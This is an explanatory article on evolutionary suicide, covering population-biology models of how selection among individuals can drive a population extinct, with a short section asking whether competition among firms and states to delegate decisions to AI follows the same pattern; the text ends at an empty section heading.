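# Evolutionary suicide: when selection among individuals ruins the population, and whether competition to delegate to AI works the same way

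## How selection can favour a trait that destroys the population

Evolutionary suicide, which some biologists call Darwinian extinction, is the extinction of a population through its own adaptation. A trait spreads because it helps its carriers compete with their rivals, but the population can then no longer maintain its numbers. Ecologists have studied this mostly in mathematical models. It conflicts with an old expectation that natural selection leaves a species better able to survive.

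The usual example is a forest. A tree that outgrows its neighbours gets more sunlight and shades them. Its offspring inherit its height, and over many generations the average tree becomes taller. When all the trees are tall, none has an advantage over the others, yet each puts resources into wood that could have gone into seed, and may take longer to mature. The forest ends up with fewer trees, or with trees that replace themselves more slowly, and if the process continues far enough, the forest may disappear. Dieckmann and Ferrière (2004), in *Adaptive Dynamics and Evolving Biodiversity*, present the example this way and credit its conclusion to the British geneticist J. B. S. Haldane (1932), in *The Causes of Evolution*.

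Haldane argued in his book that most Darwinian reasoning of his day wrongly assumed that selection always makes an organism fitter in its struggle with the environment. He thought this was true of a rare and scattered species, whose members seldom meet. In a dense species, members compete with one another, as plants do for space, and a trait that helps an individual compete can prove "ultimately disastrous for the species". He cited fossil lineages that grew enormous horns and spines before they died out, but admitted that all such cases were somewhat uncertain.

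The same book reports an experiment with real plants that comes close to the forest example. In work published in 1928, the botanist Sukatschew took three lines of dandelion, A, B and C, from one lawn in Leningrad. These dandelions reproduce without mating, so each line breeds true. He grew the lines separately and mixed together, both widely spaced and 3 centimetres apart. In the crowded mixed plots, the tallest line, C, survived best, with 42.0 per cent of its plants dead in the second year, against 77.4 per cent of A and 80.4 per cent of B. The order was reversed in the crowded plots that held a single line, where C lost 75.9 per cent of its plants, A 73.2 per cent and B 51.1 per cent. At these death rates, a crowded lawn of B would lose a larger share of its plants once C had replaced B.

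Haldane concluded from this only that fitness depends on the environment in a complicated way. The lines differed in more than height, the counts cover two years, and no plot died out. Still, the experiment shows that a type can outcompete others when grown with them, yet do worst when grown only with its own kind. The evidence that height is wasteful is stronger. According to *Mechanisms of plant competition for nutrients, water and light*, competition for light has selected for plants taller than would be optimal without competitors. The idea that such competition could drive a population extinct remains an extrapolation.

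### Why the population's survival does not count

Selection works through differences in reproduction between individuals that live at the same time. A variant becomes more common if it leaves more offspring than those around it, whether it produces more itself or causes its neighbours to produce fewer. Suppose that growing taller makes a tree produce five fewer seeds and makes each of its neighbours produce ten fewer. Height then spreads because tall trees make up a larger share of the next generation, even though that generation is smaller.

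Far more pollen grains land on a flower than it has ovules, and the first to reach the ovules usually fertilise them. Haldane concluded that a gene that greatly speeds the growth of the pollen tube will spread even if it leaves the adult plant moderately worse off.

Selection among groups could in principle work against the ruinous trait. If whole populations die out and others take their place, those that remain will tend to be the ones without the trait. But this requires many separate populations, and populations are usually replaced much more slowly than the individuals in them.

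The contrary expectation has a long history. Dieckmann and Ferrière trace it to Darwin, who wrote that natural selection would never produce in a being anything injurious to itself, and to later biologists who assumed that evolution maximises some measure such as the growth rate. They show that survival need not improve even where that assumption is correct. In their example a population of size N has, in the next generation, the size

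N × r × e^(−αN),

where r is the number of offspring an individual would leave in an empty habitat and α is the strength of crowding. A mutant can spread only if its r is higher, so selection drives r upwards. The average population size, (ln r)/α, rises too. But a high r also makes the population overshoot and crash. With α at 0.01, a population with r = 5 settles at about 161 individuals. With r = 20 the average is about 300, and yet numbers can fall from 736 to 9 in a single generation, after which a little bad luck is enough to finish the population.

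### The terms, and a field with invented numbers

Most of the models use adaptive dynamics, a method that follows evolution by determining, step by step, which rare variants can spread in the current population. The common type is called the resident and the rare variant the mutant. Invasion fitness is the mutant's long-term growth rate per head in the environment the resident has created. The mutant can spread if this rate is positive and soon disappears if it is negative.

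Suppose a field has room for 1,000 annual plants. If all the plants have the lowest height, 0, each leaves 2 seedlings. Each step of height reduces a plant's seedlings by 0.3, because growing wood uses resources that would otherwise go into seed. In a full field, a plant also gains 0.6 seedlings for each step it is taller than its average neighbour, because it gets more light, and loses 0.6 for each step it is shorter. Any seedlings beyond 1,000 die for lack of room.

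| Height of the residents | Seedlings per resident | Seedlings of a single plant one step taller |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.0 | 2.3 |
| 1 | 1.7 | 2.0 |
| 2 | 1.4 | 1.7 |
| 3 | 1.1 | 1.4 |
| 4 | 0.8 | – |

In each of the first four rows, the taller mutant leaves 0.3 more seedlings than each resident. Each time the mutant takes over, every plant ends up leaving 0.3 fewer seedlings than before. Up to height 3, the field stays full because each plant still leaves more than one seedling, so counting the plants would not reveal the decline.

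A mutant of height 4 appears among residents of height 3. The residents produce 1,100 seedlings for 1,000 places, so ten seedlings in eleven get a place, and the mutant's 1.4 seedlings become 1.27 grown plants on average. Its invasion fitness is positive because its numbers grow by 27 per cent a generation while it is rare. But a field containing only these taller plants produces 0.8 seedlings per plant, so its population declines. The viability boundary, the trait value beyond which a population of one type cannot sustain itself, lies between heights 3 and 4. The mutant can cross it because it takes light from the shorter plants around it. Once tall plants make up more than a third of the field, the average plant leaves less than one seedling and the field begins to thin.

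The population is not yet doomed, because a spreading trait changes the conditions on which every member depends, and this environmental feedback can also make the trait a disadvantage. Plants shade one another less when they are sparse. If the benefit of height shrinks in proportion to the number of plants, then below 500 plants an extra step of height does a plant more harm than good, short plants again outcompete tall ones, and the field can recover.

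An Allee effect blocks this escape from extinction. Growth per head falls when the population becomes sparse, and below some density the population dies out. Dieckmann and Ferrière mention two causes, a shortage of mates and a concentration of predators on the few individuals left. Suppose that pollinating insects stop visiting the field when fewer than 600 plants remain. About eight generations after the tall plants reach a third of the field, the number of plants drops below 600. Tall plants still have the advantage at that density, so the short plants have not recovered, and without pollinators they set no seed either.

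This is evolutionary suicide in the strict sense, because selection has carried a viable population across a boundary beyond which it cannot persist. Dieckmann and Ferrière separate it from two milder outcomes. In evolutionary deterioration, selection gradually shrinks a population until chance events drive it extinct. In evolutionary collapse, the population falls suddenly to a much lower level and survives there, vulnerable to chance events. The example suggests that the distinction matters because, when a decline is gradual, the thinning of the population can weaken the competition that caused it. Formal models of competition for height and body size make this point precise.

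### Other ways to die out

Most explanations of extinction begin with an outside change, such as a new climate or predator, to which a species fails to adapt in time. More evolution would have helped in these cases, and biologists speak of evolutionary rescue when a population in a changed environment does better with evolution than it would have done without it. Evolutionary suicide needs no outside change, and faster evolution can bring extinction sooner. Ferriere and Legendre (2013), in *Eco-evolutionary feedbacks, adaptive dynamics and evolutionary rescue theory*, therefore expect that low genetic variation, normally a handicap, may reduce the threat. For sexual populations, Dieckmann and Ferrière agree that a lack of variation slows the approach to the boundary, but they also find that wide variation can hold a population there for a time, because individuals with the most extreme trait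 values die first and their loss eases competition for the rest.

The two kinds of extinction can also combine. Ferriere and Legendre use the term evolutionary trapping for cases where a population keeps adapting to a changing environment and this adaptation leads it to evolutionary suicide. Fishing may be a practical example. In a model that Dieckmann and Ferrière describe, a fleet removes a constant weight of fish each year. This selects for fish that mature younger and smaller, and at some point that adaptation can wipe out the stock.

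Mutational meltdown is a different process, in which harmful mutations build up in a small population because chance can outweigh selection. Haldane reports the statistician R. A. Fisher's rule of thumb that selection stops being effective when an advantage or disadvantage is smaller than one divided by the population size. Among 50 individuals that threshold is 2 per cent, so a mutation that lowers fitness by 1 per cent can spread to the whole population by chance. Each such mutation shrinks the population and makes it more likely that another will spread the same way. Meltdown thus happens where selection is too weak to remove harmful traits, whereas selection in the field of tall plants was strong throughout and strongest while the field was full.

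The closest parallel to evolutionary suicide comes from outside biology, in the ecologist Garrett Hardin's 1968 essay *The Tragedy of the Commons*, about herders who share a pasture. Suppose there are ten herders, and each extra animal is worth 1 to its owner but does 2 in damage to the grazing, shared equally among them. The owner gains 1 and bears only 0.2 in damage, so he comes out 0.8 ahead, while the group as a whole loses 1. Every herder has the same incentive to add animals, and together they overgraze the pasture.

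Evolutionary suicide is the evolutionary form of this tragedy, with extinction as the result. Inheritance replaces the herders' reckoning, so no plant has to calculate anything. But the tragedy need not end in extinction. A commons can stay overgrazed for a very long time, with thin cattle and poor herders, and a forest can stay wastefully tall. Haldane himself compared the costs of rivalry within a species to armaments, subsidies and tariffs. These absorb wealth that many people thought a nation could use better, but a nation can survive the loss.

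Herders, unlike trees, can also agree on a limit. The biologist Richard Dawkins imagined a "Forest of Friendship" whose trees had made a pact to stay short and were all better off. *Wheat and rice fields are "forests of friendship"*, a blog post on crops, points out that farmland already contains something like it. Modern wheat and rice are semi-dwarf varieties that stay short because breeders and farmers decide which plants leave seed. Many would not last long if they had to compete without that help.

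### The question about AI

Several writers have argued that firms and states now face a similar competition over AI, and others dispute it. The trait here is delegation, which means letting an AI system make or carry out decisions that people used to make, with less human checking. A firm that delegates may work faster and more cheaply than a rival whose staff still review each decision, and a government may fear that another government will gain the same advantage. For the comparison with the field of tall plants to hold, delegation would have to benefit each competitor whatever the others do, both when few have delegated and when nearly all have. Its spread would have to damage something they all rely on, such as people's ability to notice and correct the systems' mistakes. There would also have to be a point of no return, after which those who wanted to take decisions back could no longer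 do so. Without that last condition, the parallel is with the overgrazed pasture, where the damage is serious but there is still time for a remedy. Firms and states can also foresee a danger, copy one another and make rules, so the comparison cannot rest on biology alone. Anyone making it must also specify who would be ruined. If the competitors carried on while the people who depend on them lost their livelihoods or their lives, the closer biological term would be evolutionary murder, in which the evolution of one population drives a different one extinct.

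## Three models of competition for height and body size

Whether the field of tall plants could recover depended on what happened to the advantage of height once the plants became sparse. The outcomes of three published models of body size depend on the same thing. Each model describes a single species with asymmetric competition, meaning that the smaller of two competitors suffers more. As in the field, greater size reduces reproduction, but selection can still favour it in all three models. The population dwindles indefinitely in one model, drops to a lower level and survives in another, and dies out in the third.

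Let x be the size of the residents, x′ the size of a rare mutant, N the density at which the residents settle, and f(x′, x) the mutant's invasion fitness. A mutant of the residents' own size does as well as they do, so f(x, x) = 0, and solving this equation gives N. The selection gradient g(x) is the slope of f with respect to x′ at x′ = x, which is the fitness a mutant gains per unit of extra size. If g(x) is positive, slightly larger mutants spread and the population evolves towards larger size, and if it is negative, size decreases.

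### Deterioration: numbers shrink but never reach zero

Matsuda and Abrams (1994), in *Runaway evolution to self-extinction under asymmetrical competition*, used the Lotka–Volterra equations, the textbook description of competition. In these equations a population grows until it reaches its carrying capacity K, the number of individuals the habitat can support. As Dieckmann and Ferrière describe the model, carrying capacity falls with size:

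K(x) = K₀ e^(−C(x)),

where C(x) is the cost of being size x. A mutant that is larger than the residents feels less competition from them, by a factor e^(−A(x′ − x)), where A is the advantage that comes with the difference in size. The mutant's growth rate per head is then

f(x′, x) = r [1 − e^(−A(x′ − x)) N / K(x′)],

where r is the growth rate in an empty habitat. The residents settle at N = K(x). Putting that into the formula and taking the slope gives

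g(x) = r [A′(0) − C′(x)],

in which the dashes on A and C stand for slopes.

The result does not depend on N because competition in this model depends on how full the habitat is relative to its carrying capacity, and a population at equilibrium always fills it. A few large animals are therefore as crowded as many small ones, and the advantage of size does not weaken as numbers fall. Size keeps increasing as long as an extra unit of size helps an individual more than it harms it.

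Suppose that K₀ is 1,000 and that each unit of size adds 0.2 to the advantage and 0.1 to the cost. The population has 368 members at size 10, about 7 at size 50 and 0.05 at size 100. The last figure is biologically meaningless, but the equations allow it, and they never give zero at any finite size. Dieckmann and Ferrière therefore class the model as evolutionary deterioration, despite the title of the original paper. The population can only die out by chance, and they report that Mathias and Kisdi (2002) observed such extinctions when they simulated separate individuals.

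The runaway also continues only if the penalty for larger size stays low. If the penalty is 0.01x² instead, each extra unit of size adds 0.2 to it by the time size reaches 10, and evolution stops there with 368 individuals. Kisdi mentions that a race for size may also end because a shrinking population weakens the competition that drove it. The form of competition Matsuda and Abrams chose rules this out.

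### Collapse: the population falls to a lower equilibrium

Competition does relax in the model that Dercole, Ferrière and Rinaldi (2002), in *Ecological Bistability and Evolutionary Reversals under Asymmetrical Competition*, analysed. A population of one size grows, per head, at the rate

r(x) − a₀N − pN/(N² + h²).

Here r(x) is the growth rate before losses to crowding or predators, and it falls as size increases. The term a₀N is the extra mortality from crowding. The last term can represent a predator that also eats other species. The risk to each individual is low when the species is rare, highest when N equals h, and low again when the species is abundant, because a predator can eat only a limited amount.

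As a result, a population with a given body size can have two stable densities. With the values that Dercole and colleagues use (a₀ = 0.1, p = 1, h = 0.75), a population with r = 0.7 settles at a density of either 5.1 or 0.57, depending on where it started. An unstable equilibrium lies between the two, and the population's density moves away from it in either direction. As body size increases and r falls, the upper stable density sinks towards the unstable one. They meet and vanish when r reaches 0.61, at a density of 2.85. Mathematicians call this point a fold bifurcation. A population that crosses it drops to a density of 0.42, a loss of 85 per cent.

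The selection gradient is

g(x) = r′(x) + βN.

The first term is negative and represents the reproduction an individual loses per extra unit of size. In the second, β measures how asymmetric competition is, or how much of the pressure from each neighbour an individual escapes per extra unit of size. The benefit of size is now proportional to the number of neighbours, so it shrinks when the population does. Dercole and colleagues tried three values of β and found three outcomes. To see why, suppose an extra unit of size reduces reproduction by 0.6 near the fold.

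| β | Benefit of size before the drop (density 2.85) | Benefit after the drop (density 0.42) | Outcome in the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | 0.34 | 0.05 | Size stops increasing before the fold, and the population stays abundant |
| 0.33 | 0.94 | 0.14 | The population drops, selection reverses, and an endless cycle begins |
| 1.6 | 4.57 | 0.68 | The population drops, and individuals stay large and scarce |

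In the cycle, smaller size spreads after the drop until r has risen to 0.75. The lower equilibrium then vanishes and the density jumps from 0.85 to about 5.8. At this higher density, selection favours large size again, and the population evolves back towards the fold. The cycle can repeat without any change outside the population.

The mutant that causes the collapse does not survive it. A mutant slightly too large for the upper equilibrium invades, and its spread pushes the residents off that equilibrium. Its size is a handicap at the lower density, so it dies out, and the original residents remain at a fraction of their former numbers.

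Field data don't yet show how often this happens. Dercole and colleagues cite one study of shore animals in temperate Chile that found large species were rarer, and another in tropical Panama that found no such pattern. They suggest that a link between size and rarity may be hard to detect because permanent scarcity can evolve at intermediate sizes as well as large ones. The model is therefore compatible with both studies, so neither tests it well.

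### Suicide: both positive equilibria vanish

Gyllenberg and Parvinen (2001), in *Necessary and sufficient conditions for evolutionary suicide*, showed that a population can evolve to outright extinction even in a simple model without separate local populations. Dieckmann and Ferrière give the invasion fitness for their model of body size as

f(x′, x) = b(x′) N/(1 + N) − d − a(x − x′) N.

The terms are as follows:

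- b(x′) is the mutant's birth rate when mates are plentiful. It is highest at an intermediate size and falls beyond it.
- N/(1 + N) is the Allee effect, which reduces births by half at a density of 1 and by about 9 per cent at a density of 10.
- d is a death rate that is the same for every size and density.
- a(x − x′) is the competitive pressure that each resident puts on the mutant. It rises with the resident's size advantage, so a larger mutant suffers less. Multiplying by N gives the pressure from all the residents together.

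Setting x′ equal to x gives the density at which the residents settle. Writing a₀ for a(0), the pressure between equals, the condition is

b(x) N/(1 + N) = d + a₀N.

This is a quadratic equation in N. It has two positive solutions if b(x) is greater than (√a₀ + √d)² and none if it is smaller. The upper solution is stable. The lower one is the threshold below which the population dies out. Extinction is itself a stable state at every size. With d = 1 and a₀ = 0.01, the densities are:

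| Birth rate b(x) | Stable density | Threshold density |
|---|---|---|
| 2.00 | 98 | 1.0 |
| 1.50 | 47 | 2.1 |
| 1.30 | 25 | 4.0 |
| 1.21 | 10 | 10 |
| 1.20 | none | none |

The selection gradient comes from taking the slope of each term of f with respect to x′. The birth term gives b′(x)N/(1 + N), and d gives nothing because it does not depend on size. Raising x′ makes x − x′ smaller and so relieves the mutant of competition, which adds βN, where β is the slope of the function a at zero. Together,

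g(x) = b′(x) N/(1 + N) + βN.

Up to the most fertile size, neither term of the gradient selects against larger size. Beyond it, b′(x) is negative, and size keeps increasing only if β is greater than −b′(x)/(1 + N). This condition becomes harder to meet as N falls. But the stable density stays at or above √(d/a₀), which is 10 in the table, until the two equilibria vanish, so a large enough β keeps the gradient positive all the way to the boundary.

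Suppose each extra unit of size reduces an individual's births by 0.1. Selection then favours larger size at a density of 98 if β is above 0.001, and at a density of 10 if β is above 0.0091. A β of 0.01 is enough across this range of densities. This asymmetry is strong, because an individual one unit larger than its neighbours would escape their competition entirely.

For example, residents with a birth rate of 1.22 settle at a density of 13.7. A mutant 0.2 units larger has a birth rate of only 1.20, too low to maintain a population of its own. Among the residents, the Allee effect reduces its birth rate to 1.118. Subtracting 1 for mortality and 0.110 for competition leaves a growth rate of about +0.009, so the mutant spreads. Once it has replaced the residents, the population has no positive equilibrium and declines to zero. Below a density of 9, selection favours smaller individuals again,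 as it does after the collapse in the model of Dercole and colleagues. In their model the population settles at a lower density, which gives selection time to work, but in this one it keeps falling once it is below the threshold, whichever size selection favours.

An Allee effect does not make this outcome inevitable. *Evolution of Site-Selection Stabilizes Population Dynamics, Promotes Even Distribution of Individuals* (Parvinen and Brännström, 2016) models animals that choose where to settle according to how many others are already there, as parasitic mites do on honey bees. Selection generally steadied the population's numbers and only occasionally caused extinction, although some versions had a strong Allee effect in which lone individuals could not reproduce.

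### Why a gradual decline to zero rules out suicide

Without the Allee effect, the population in the last example does not go extinct. Growth per head becomes b(x) − d − a₀N, so the stable density is (b(x) − d)/a₀, which falls smoothly to zero as the birth rate approaches the death rate. The selection gradient becomes b′(x) + βN, or −0.1 + 0.01N with the numbers above. It reaches zero, and size stops increasing, when the density has fallen to 10 and the birth rate to 1.1. The population survives at this birth rate, which is lower than the one at which the population with the Allee effect died out.

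Evolutionary suicide requires an abrupt transition to extinction. Gyllenberg, Parvinen and Dieckmann (2002) proved this rule for a model in which the evolving trait was the tendency to leave one's home patch, and Gyllenberg and Parvinen extended it to a wide class of models. Dieckmann and Ferrière give a short proof for models with one trait and one population density.

Let x_c be the boundary, and let populations with x above x_c be viable. If the equilibrium density goes smoothly to zero at x_c, the population near the boundary generally behaves as

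dN/dt = r [(x − x_c) − N/K] N,

where r and K are positive constants that set the scales of time and density. The population settles at N = K(x − x_c), which is zero at the boundary. A mutant x′ in a population of density N grows, per head, at r[(x′ − x_c) − N/K].

The invasion fitness must meet two conditions. If the residents are exactly at the boundary, N is zero, so f(x′, x_c) = r(x′ − x_c). And a mutant identical to the residents has no advantage, so f(x, x) = 0 for every x. Now assume that close to the boundary f changes in a straight line with each trait, as a smooth function generally does over short distances:

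f(x′, x) = m(x′ − x_c) + n(x − x_c).

The first condition makes m equal to r, and the second makes n equal to −r. This leaves

f(x′, x) = r(x′ − x).

The selection gradient is r, which is positive, so mutants with a larger x spread through the population. Because a larger x lies further inside the viable region, selection moves the population away from the boundary.

An almost empty habitat contains hardly any rivals, so a mutant there gains nothing from being able to beat others. Its growth depends on how well its type would do alone, and types that do better alone are on the viable side of the boundary.

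The mathematician Mats Gyllenberg concludes that evolutionary suicide begins at a relatively high density, so a species that gradually dwindles to nothing has died out by another mechanism. That density can already be far below its original level, as in the table above, where it had fallen from 98 to 10. Dieckmann and Ferrière apply the same reasoning to predators and prey. Suppose a predator must match its prey in some trait, such as the size of its mouth, and the prey evolves away from the match. If the predator then declines gradually to zero, its own evolution cannot have contributed, and the prey's evolution is the whole cause, which is called evolutionary murder. As the predator becomes scarce, it also produces fewer mutants, which makes it even less able to catch up.

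### Assumptions and exceptions

The rule applies to deterministic models, in which chance plays no part, and to evolution by small steps. It covers changes at an equilibrium, and the boundary must lie at a finite value of the trait. Invasion fitness must also have a definite value when the population is extinct, because the proof starts from residents at zero density.

The runaway of Matsuda and Abrams does not break the rule because it has no boundary at any finite size. Boldin and Kisdi (2016) point out in *Evolutionary suicide through a non-catastrophic bifurcation* that Webb (2003) also includes gradual extinctions of this kind, in which the trait evolves without limit, in *A complete classification of Darwinian extinction in ecological interactions*. Boldin and Kisdi found a gradual extinction at a finite trait value in pathogens, which is possible because the requirement about invasion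 fitness fails.

Their model assumes frequency-dependent transmission, meaning that each host meets the same number of other hosts per day however many are left. Biologists often assume this for sexually transmitted diseases, because animals seek out mates even when mates are scarce. What matters to a strain is then the share s of hosts that are still uninfected, whatever their number. If v′ is a mutant strain's virulence (the rate at which it kills its hosts), T(v′) its transmission rate and μ the hosts' death rate from other causes, the mutant's growth rate is

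T(v′)s − μ − v′.

When the hosts are extinct, s is zero divided by zero, so this expression is undefined and the proof does not apply. As the host population shrinks towards zero, s approaches a limit that need not be 1, so strains may still be competing for a small share of uninfected hosts when very few hosts remain. As in Matsuda and Abrams's model, competition does not weaken as numbers fall, and selection can carry the pathogen across the boundary. The pathogen's evolution then drives both its host and itself extinct, which makes this a case of evolutionary suicide.

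Evolution towards either lower or higher virulence can drive the hosts extinct. In one example, infected hosts have half the birth rate of healthy ones. Mild strains settle at a virulence of 0.84 and the hosts survive. Strains that start above 6.25 evolve to become milder, so infected hosts live longer and the infection reaches more of the population. Births fall, and the host population shrinks smoothly to zero as virulence drops to 6.25. If the hosts' death rate from other causes at low density is raised from 0.01 to 0.8, mild strains also eliminate the hosts, by evolving towards higher virulence until it reaches about 0.85.

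How far this exception applies to real diseases depends on how often hosts come into contact when they are very sparse. Boldin and Kisdi show that if contacts fall to zero as the hosts disappear, and there is no Allee effect, the strict form of suicide is again impossible. For sexually transmitted diseases, they expect the pathogen to reduce the host population to a size so small that it can die out by chance. They think constant contact is more accurate for herd animals, which stay close together even when few are left.

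In *Cannibalism prevents evolutionary suicide of ontogenetic omnivores in life‐history intraguild predation systems*, Hin and de Roos (2019) studied a case that fits the rule but has the boundary in a different place. Their model describes animals that change their diet as they grow, as many fish do. The young compete for food with another species, the consumer, and the adults eat the consumer. A fish cannot rebuild its body at maturity as a caterpillar does, so a body that is better for feeding when young is worse for hunting as an adult. In the simplest version of the model, the two abilities add up to a constant.

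This food web has two stable states. In one, adult omnivores suppress or eliminate the consumers, which leaves enough food for young omnivores. In the other, the omnivores are absent and the consumers eat so much of the shared food that young omnivores could not grow up. Selection in the model makes one life stage increasingly specialised at the expense of the other, until the food web switches abruptly to the state without omnivores. The omnivores cannot return, because the neglected stage is too poorly adapted to the new conditions. The switch is abrupt, as the rule requires, but it depends on the abundance of other species as well as on the omnivores' own numbers.

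The model uses general relationships between body size and feeding and is not fitted to any particular lake, so it shows that such an extinction is possible but not that one has occurred. Animals that change their diet in this way are nevertheless very common, and Hin and de Roos suggest that cannibalism partly explains why. When adults also eat the young of their own species, selection in the model can settle at an intermediate body form before it reaches the threshold.

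## A worked model of consumers that harvest too much

In the models of body size, a larger individual had an advantage over its competitors but was less fertile. A consumer that takes more from a shared food supply may suffer no such loss itself, because the harm is to the supply. Parvinen and Dieckmann (2013) modelled this situation in *Self-extinction through optimizing selection*. It resembles Hardin's overgrazed pasture, except that the grass can die out, and the cattle then die out too.

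Let N be the density of the resource and C the density of the consumers. Each consumer has a harvesting intensity s, which is the trait that evolves. The two densities change according to

dN/dt = N [aN/(1 + N) − d − d̃N] − sCN

dC/dt = esNC − (m + m̃C)C.

The terms and their published values are:

- aN/(1 + N) is the resource's birth rate per head, with a = 18. It contains the same Allee effect, N/(1 + N), as the model of body size in which the population died out.
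- d = 1 is the resource's death rate when it is uncrowded, and d̃ = 8 sets the extra deaths from crowding.
- sCN is the amount the consumers eat, and e = 0.9 is the efficiency with which they turn it into offspring.
- m = 0.1 is the consumers' basic death rate, and m̃ = 6 sets the extra deaths from direct competition among them.

Without consumers, the resource settles at a density of 1, or dies out if it starts below 0.125.

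The consumers are at equilibrium when C = (esN − m)/m̃. Putting this and the numbers above into the first equation gives

18N/(1 + N) = (1 − s/60) + (8 + 0.15s²)N.

The equilibrium condition in Gyllenberg and Parvinen's model of body size has the same form. Harvesting affects the resource much as extra crowding would, and the effect grows with the square of s, because each consumer takes more and the extra food supports more consumers. The equation has two solutions when s is below 4.283. They meet at that value in a fold bifurcation, and above it there are no solutions. The position of the fold comes from Parvinen and Dieckmann, but the densities below are calculated from their parameters, not taken from their paper.

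| Harvesting intensity s | Resource density | Consumer density | Resource density at the unstable equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.96 | 0.13 | 0.13 |
| 2 | 0.85 | 0.24 | 0.13 |
| 3 | 0.67 | 0.29 | 0.15 |
| 4 | 0.43 | 0.24 | 0.21 |
| 4.2 | 0.36 | 0.21 | 0.24 |
| 4.283 | 0.29 | 0.17 | 0.29 |
| 4.4 | none | none | none |

As harvesting intensifies, consumer density first rises, peaks when s is about 3.1, and then declines. At the fold, it is still about a third higher than at s = 1. By this arithmetic, only the resource density falls steadily until the sudden extinction, although Parvinen and Dieckmann describe both densities as doing so.

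### A mutant that could not live alone

A rare mutant with harvesting intensity s′ eats from the resource that the residents have left and competes with the residents. Its growth rate is es′N − m − m̃C. The residents' own growth rate, esN − m − m̃C, is zero at equilibrium. Subtracting one from the other gives the mutant's invasion fitness:

f(s′, s) = eN(s′ − s).

This is positive whenever the mutant harvests harder than the residents. A scarcer resource shrinks the advantage but can't reverse it, whereas in the models of body size, being large could become a handicap once numbers had fallen. The models differ because harvesting harder carries no penalty for the individual here, and Parvinen and Dieckmann note that a penalty could prevent the extinction.

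When residents have s = 4.2, their resource has a density of 0.362. A mutant with s = 4.4 is beyond the fold, so a population of only such mutants has no equilibrium and dies out. But among the residents, the mutant's growth rate is 0.9 × 0.362 × 0.2, or about +0.065, so it spreads.

A mixed population in this model behaves exactly like a uniform one with the same average s. That average passes 4.283 when the mutants make up about 42 per cent of the consumers. From then on the resource declines while the mutants keep outgrowing the residents.

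The consumers starve too late for the resource to recover. Consumers with s = 4.4 can still increase from low numbers when the resource density is only 0.025, but the resource needs a density of 0.125 to sustain itself even if nobody eats it. By the time food is scarce enough to stop the consumers from increasing, the resource can no longer recover, and they die out after it.

### Oscillations when consumers do not compete directly

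Parvinen and Dieckmann then set m̃ to zero, so that consumers affect one another only through the food they eat. Consumer births now balance deaths at a single resource density, N = m/(es), which is 1/(9s) with these parameters. Each value of s therefore gives only one equilibrium with consumers, which cannot disappear by colliding with a second one.

Selection in this version is optimizing, meaning that it always increases a single measure of performance. The winner is the consumer that can live on the lowest density of the resource. Gyllenberg and Parvinen had already shown that optimizing selection cannot cause suicide through a collision of two equilibria, but Parvinen and Dieckmann found that it can still cause suicide. The most efficient consumer displaces all the others, and it can be so efficient that the resource collapses.

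As s rises, the equilibrium density of the resource falls, reaching 0.5 at s = 0.222. Below that density, the Allee effect outweighs crowding, so the resource's growth rate per head increases with its density, and small disturbances get larger. The consumers respond late to each change in their food, and the densities of both consumers and resource begin to cycle.

The cycles widen as s increases. When a few consumers arrive in a habitat full of the resource, they multiply and eat the resource down, and then many of them starve. At s = 0.2234, enough of the resource remains for it to recover, and the cycle continues. At s = 0.2240, the consumers eat too much of it before they starve, and both populations die out. The change happens at about 0.2238, where the path that starts from the full habitat meets the boundary between recovery and extinction. Mathematicians call this a global bifurcation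 because analysing the system only near one equilibrium would not reveal it.

This threshold is far below 4.283 because only food limits the consumers, which reach a density of about 4.5 before the cycles start.

Parvinen and Dieckmann's other model has no separate resource. It adds an Allee effect to the overshooting population that Dieckmann and Ferrière used to show that a higher growth rate can endanger a population. With the strength of crowding set at 1, the next generation has the density

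sN² e^(−N),

where the extra factor of N stands for the difficulty of finding a mate. A mutant with a higher growth rate s always gains on the residents by the same ratio, s′/s, whatever their numbers. As s evolves upwards, the population passes from steady numbers through regular cycles to chaos, and it dies out once s exceeds about 19.63. At that value the largest population the equation allows, with a density of 10.6, leaves only 0.054 in the next generation, which is also the density below which mates are too scarce. In *Evolution of Site-Selection Stabilizes Population Dynamics*, a similar collision between chaotic fluctuations and an unstable equilibrium causes some of the extinctions.

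The significance of the multiplier s depends on what individuals do to raise it. Parvinen (2016), in *Evolution by natural selection to extinction*, derived a model of this type from the way animals harvest food, find mates and produce eggs. Selection favours higher egg survival and greater harvesting effort, both of which affect the multiplier. Higher egg survival can make the population dynamics chaotic and lead to evolutionary suicide. Greater harvesting effort changes only the scale of the densities, and the population eventually dies out by chance, which is closer to evolutionary deterioration.

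### Warning signs

With direct competition, the resource declines before the collapse, and the decline accelerates. Raising s from 4.2 to the fold, an increase of 2 per cent, reduces the resource by 19 per cent. Parvinen and Dieckmann point out that managers pay attention to a falling population whatever its cause, so they might act in time, but they would have to be counting the resource. Someone who counted only the consumers would see them increase over most of the range in the table, then find them on the brink of extinction at a density they had earlier passed through while increasing.

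Without direct competition, average densities give little warning of extinction. The resource's average over a full cycle is still 1/(9s), or about 0.50, immediately before the extinction. Parvinen and Dieckmann suggest watching for changes in the size and period of the fluctuations instead. With their parameters, this would leave little room to react, because the cycles begin at s = 0.222 and end in extinction before s has risen by 1 per cent. How long that takes depends on how fast the trait evolves.

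Researchers have also looked for statistical signals that a fold is close. A population near a fold recovers slowly from small disturbances, so its numbers vary more and each count resembles the previous one more closely, a pattern called rising autocorrelation. *Allee dynamics* (2017) describes a test with budding yeast, whose cells break down sucrose cooperatively and therefore grow best at intermediate densities. The experimenters located the fold at which the yeast populations die out and measured the warning signals as the populations approached it.

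*Early warning signals for critical transitions* (2011) uses birth rates as well as population counts to estimate how stable a population is. In a simulated population with an Allee effect, the estimate gave a clear warning well before the fold. The population passed the fold at time 12.5 but did not start to change rapidly until about 13.5, so anyone relying on counts alone would have noticed too late.

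These signals can also mislead. *Early Warning Signals and the Prosecutor's Fallacy* (2012) reports simulations of a population with an Allee effect that was not approaching a fold. Some runs still collapsed by chance. When the researchers examined only those runs in the period before collapse, they were more likely to find a false warning signal. Studies that start from famous collapses and search the earlier records for signals may therefore make the method look better than it is.

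Some systems collapse without reaching a fold. In *A minimal model for rate-induced tipping to extinction* (2026), a predator and its prey can die out because conditions change too quickly for them to follow a stable state that still exists. *Phase tipping* (2021) shows that when populations cycle, a drop in the prey's food can cause extinction if it comes while prey are declining and predators are abundant, but the system adapts to the drop at another point in the cycle. Consumers whose evolution has started such cycles could die out before they reach the threshold at 0.2238 if a bad year came at the wrong point in the cycle.

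### Plants and fungi that evolve to damage each other

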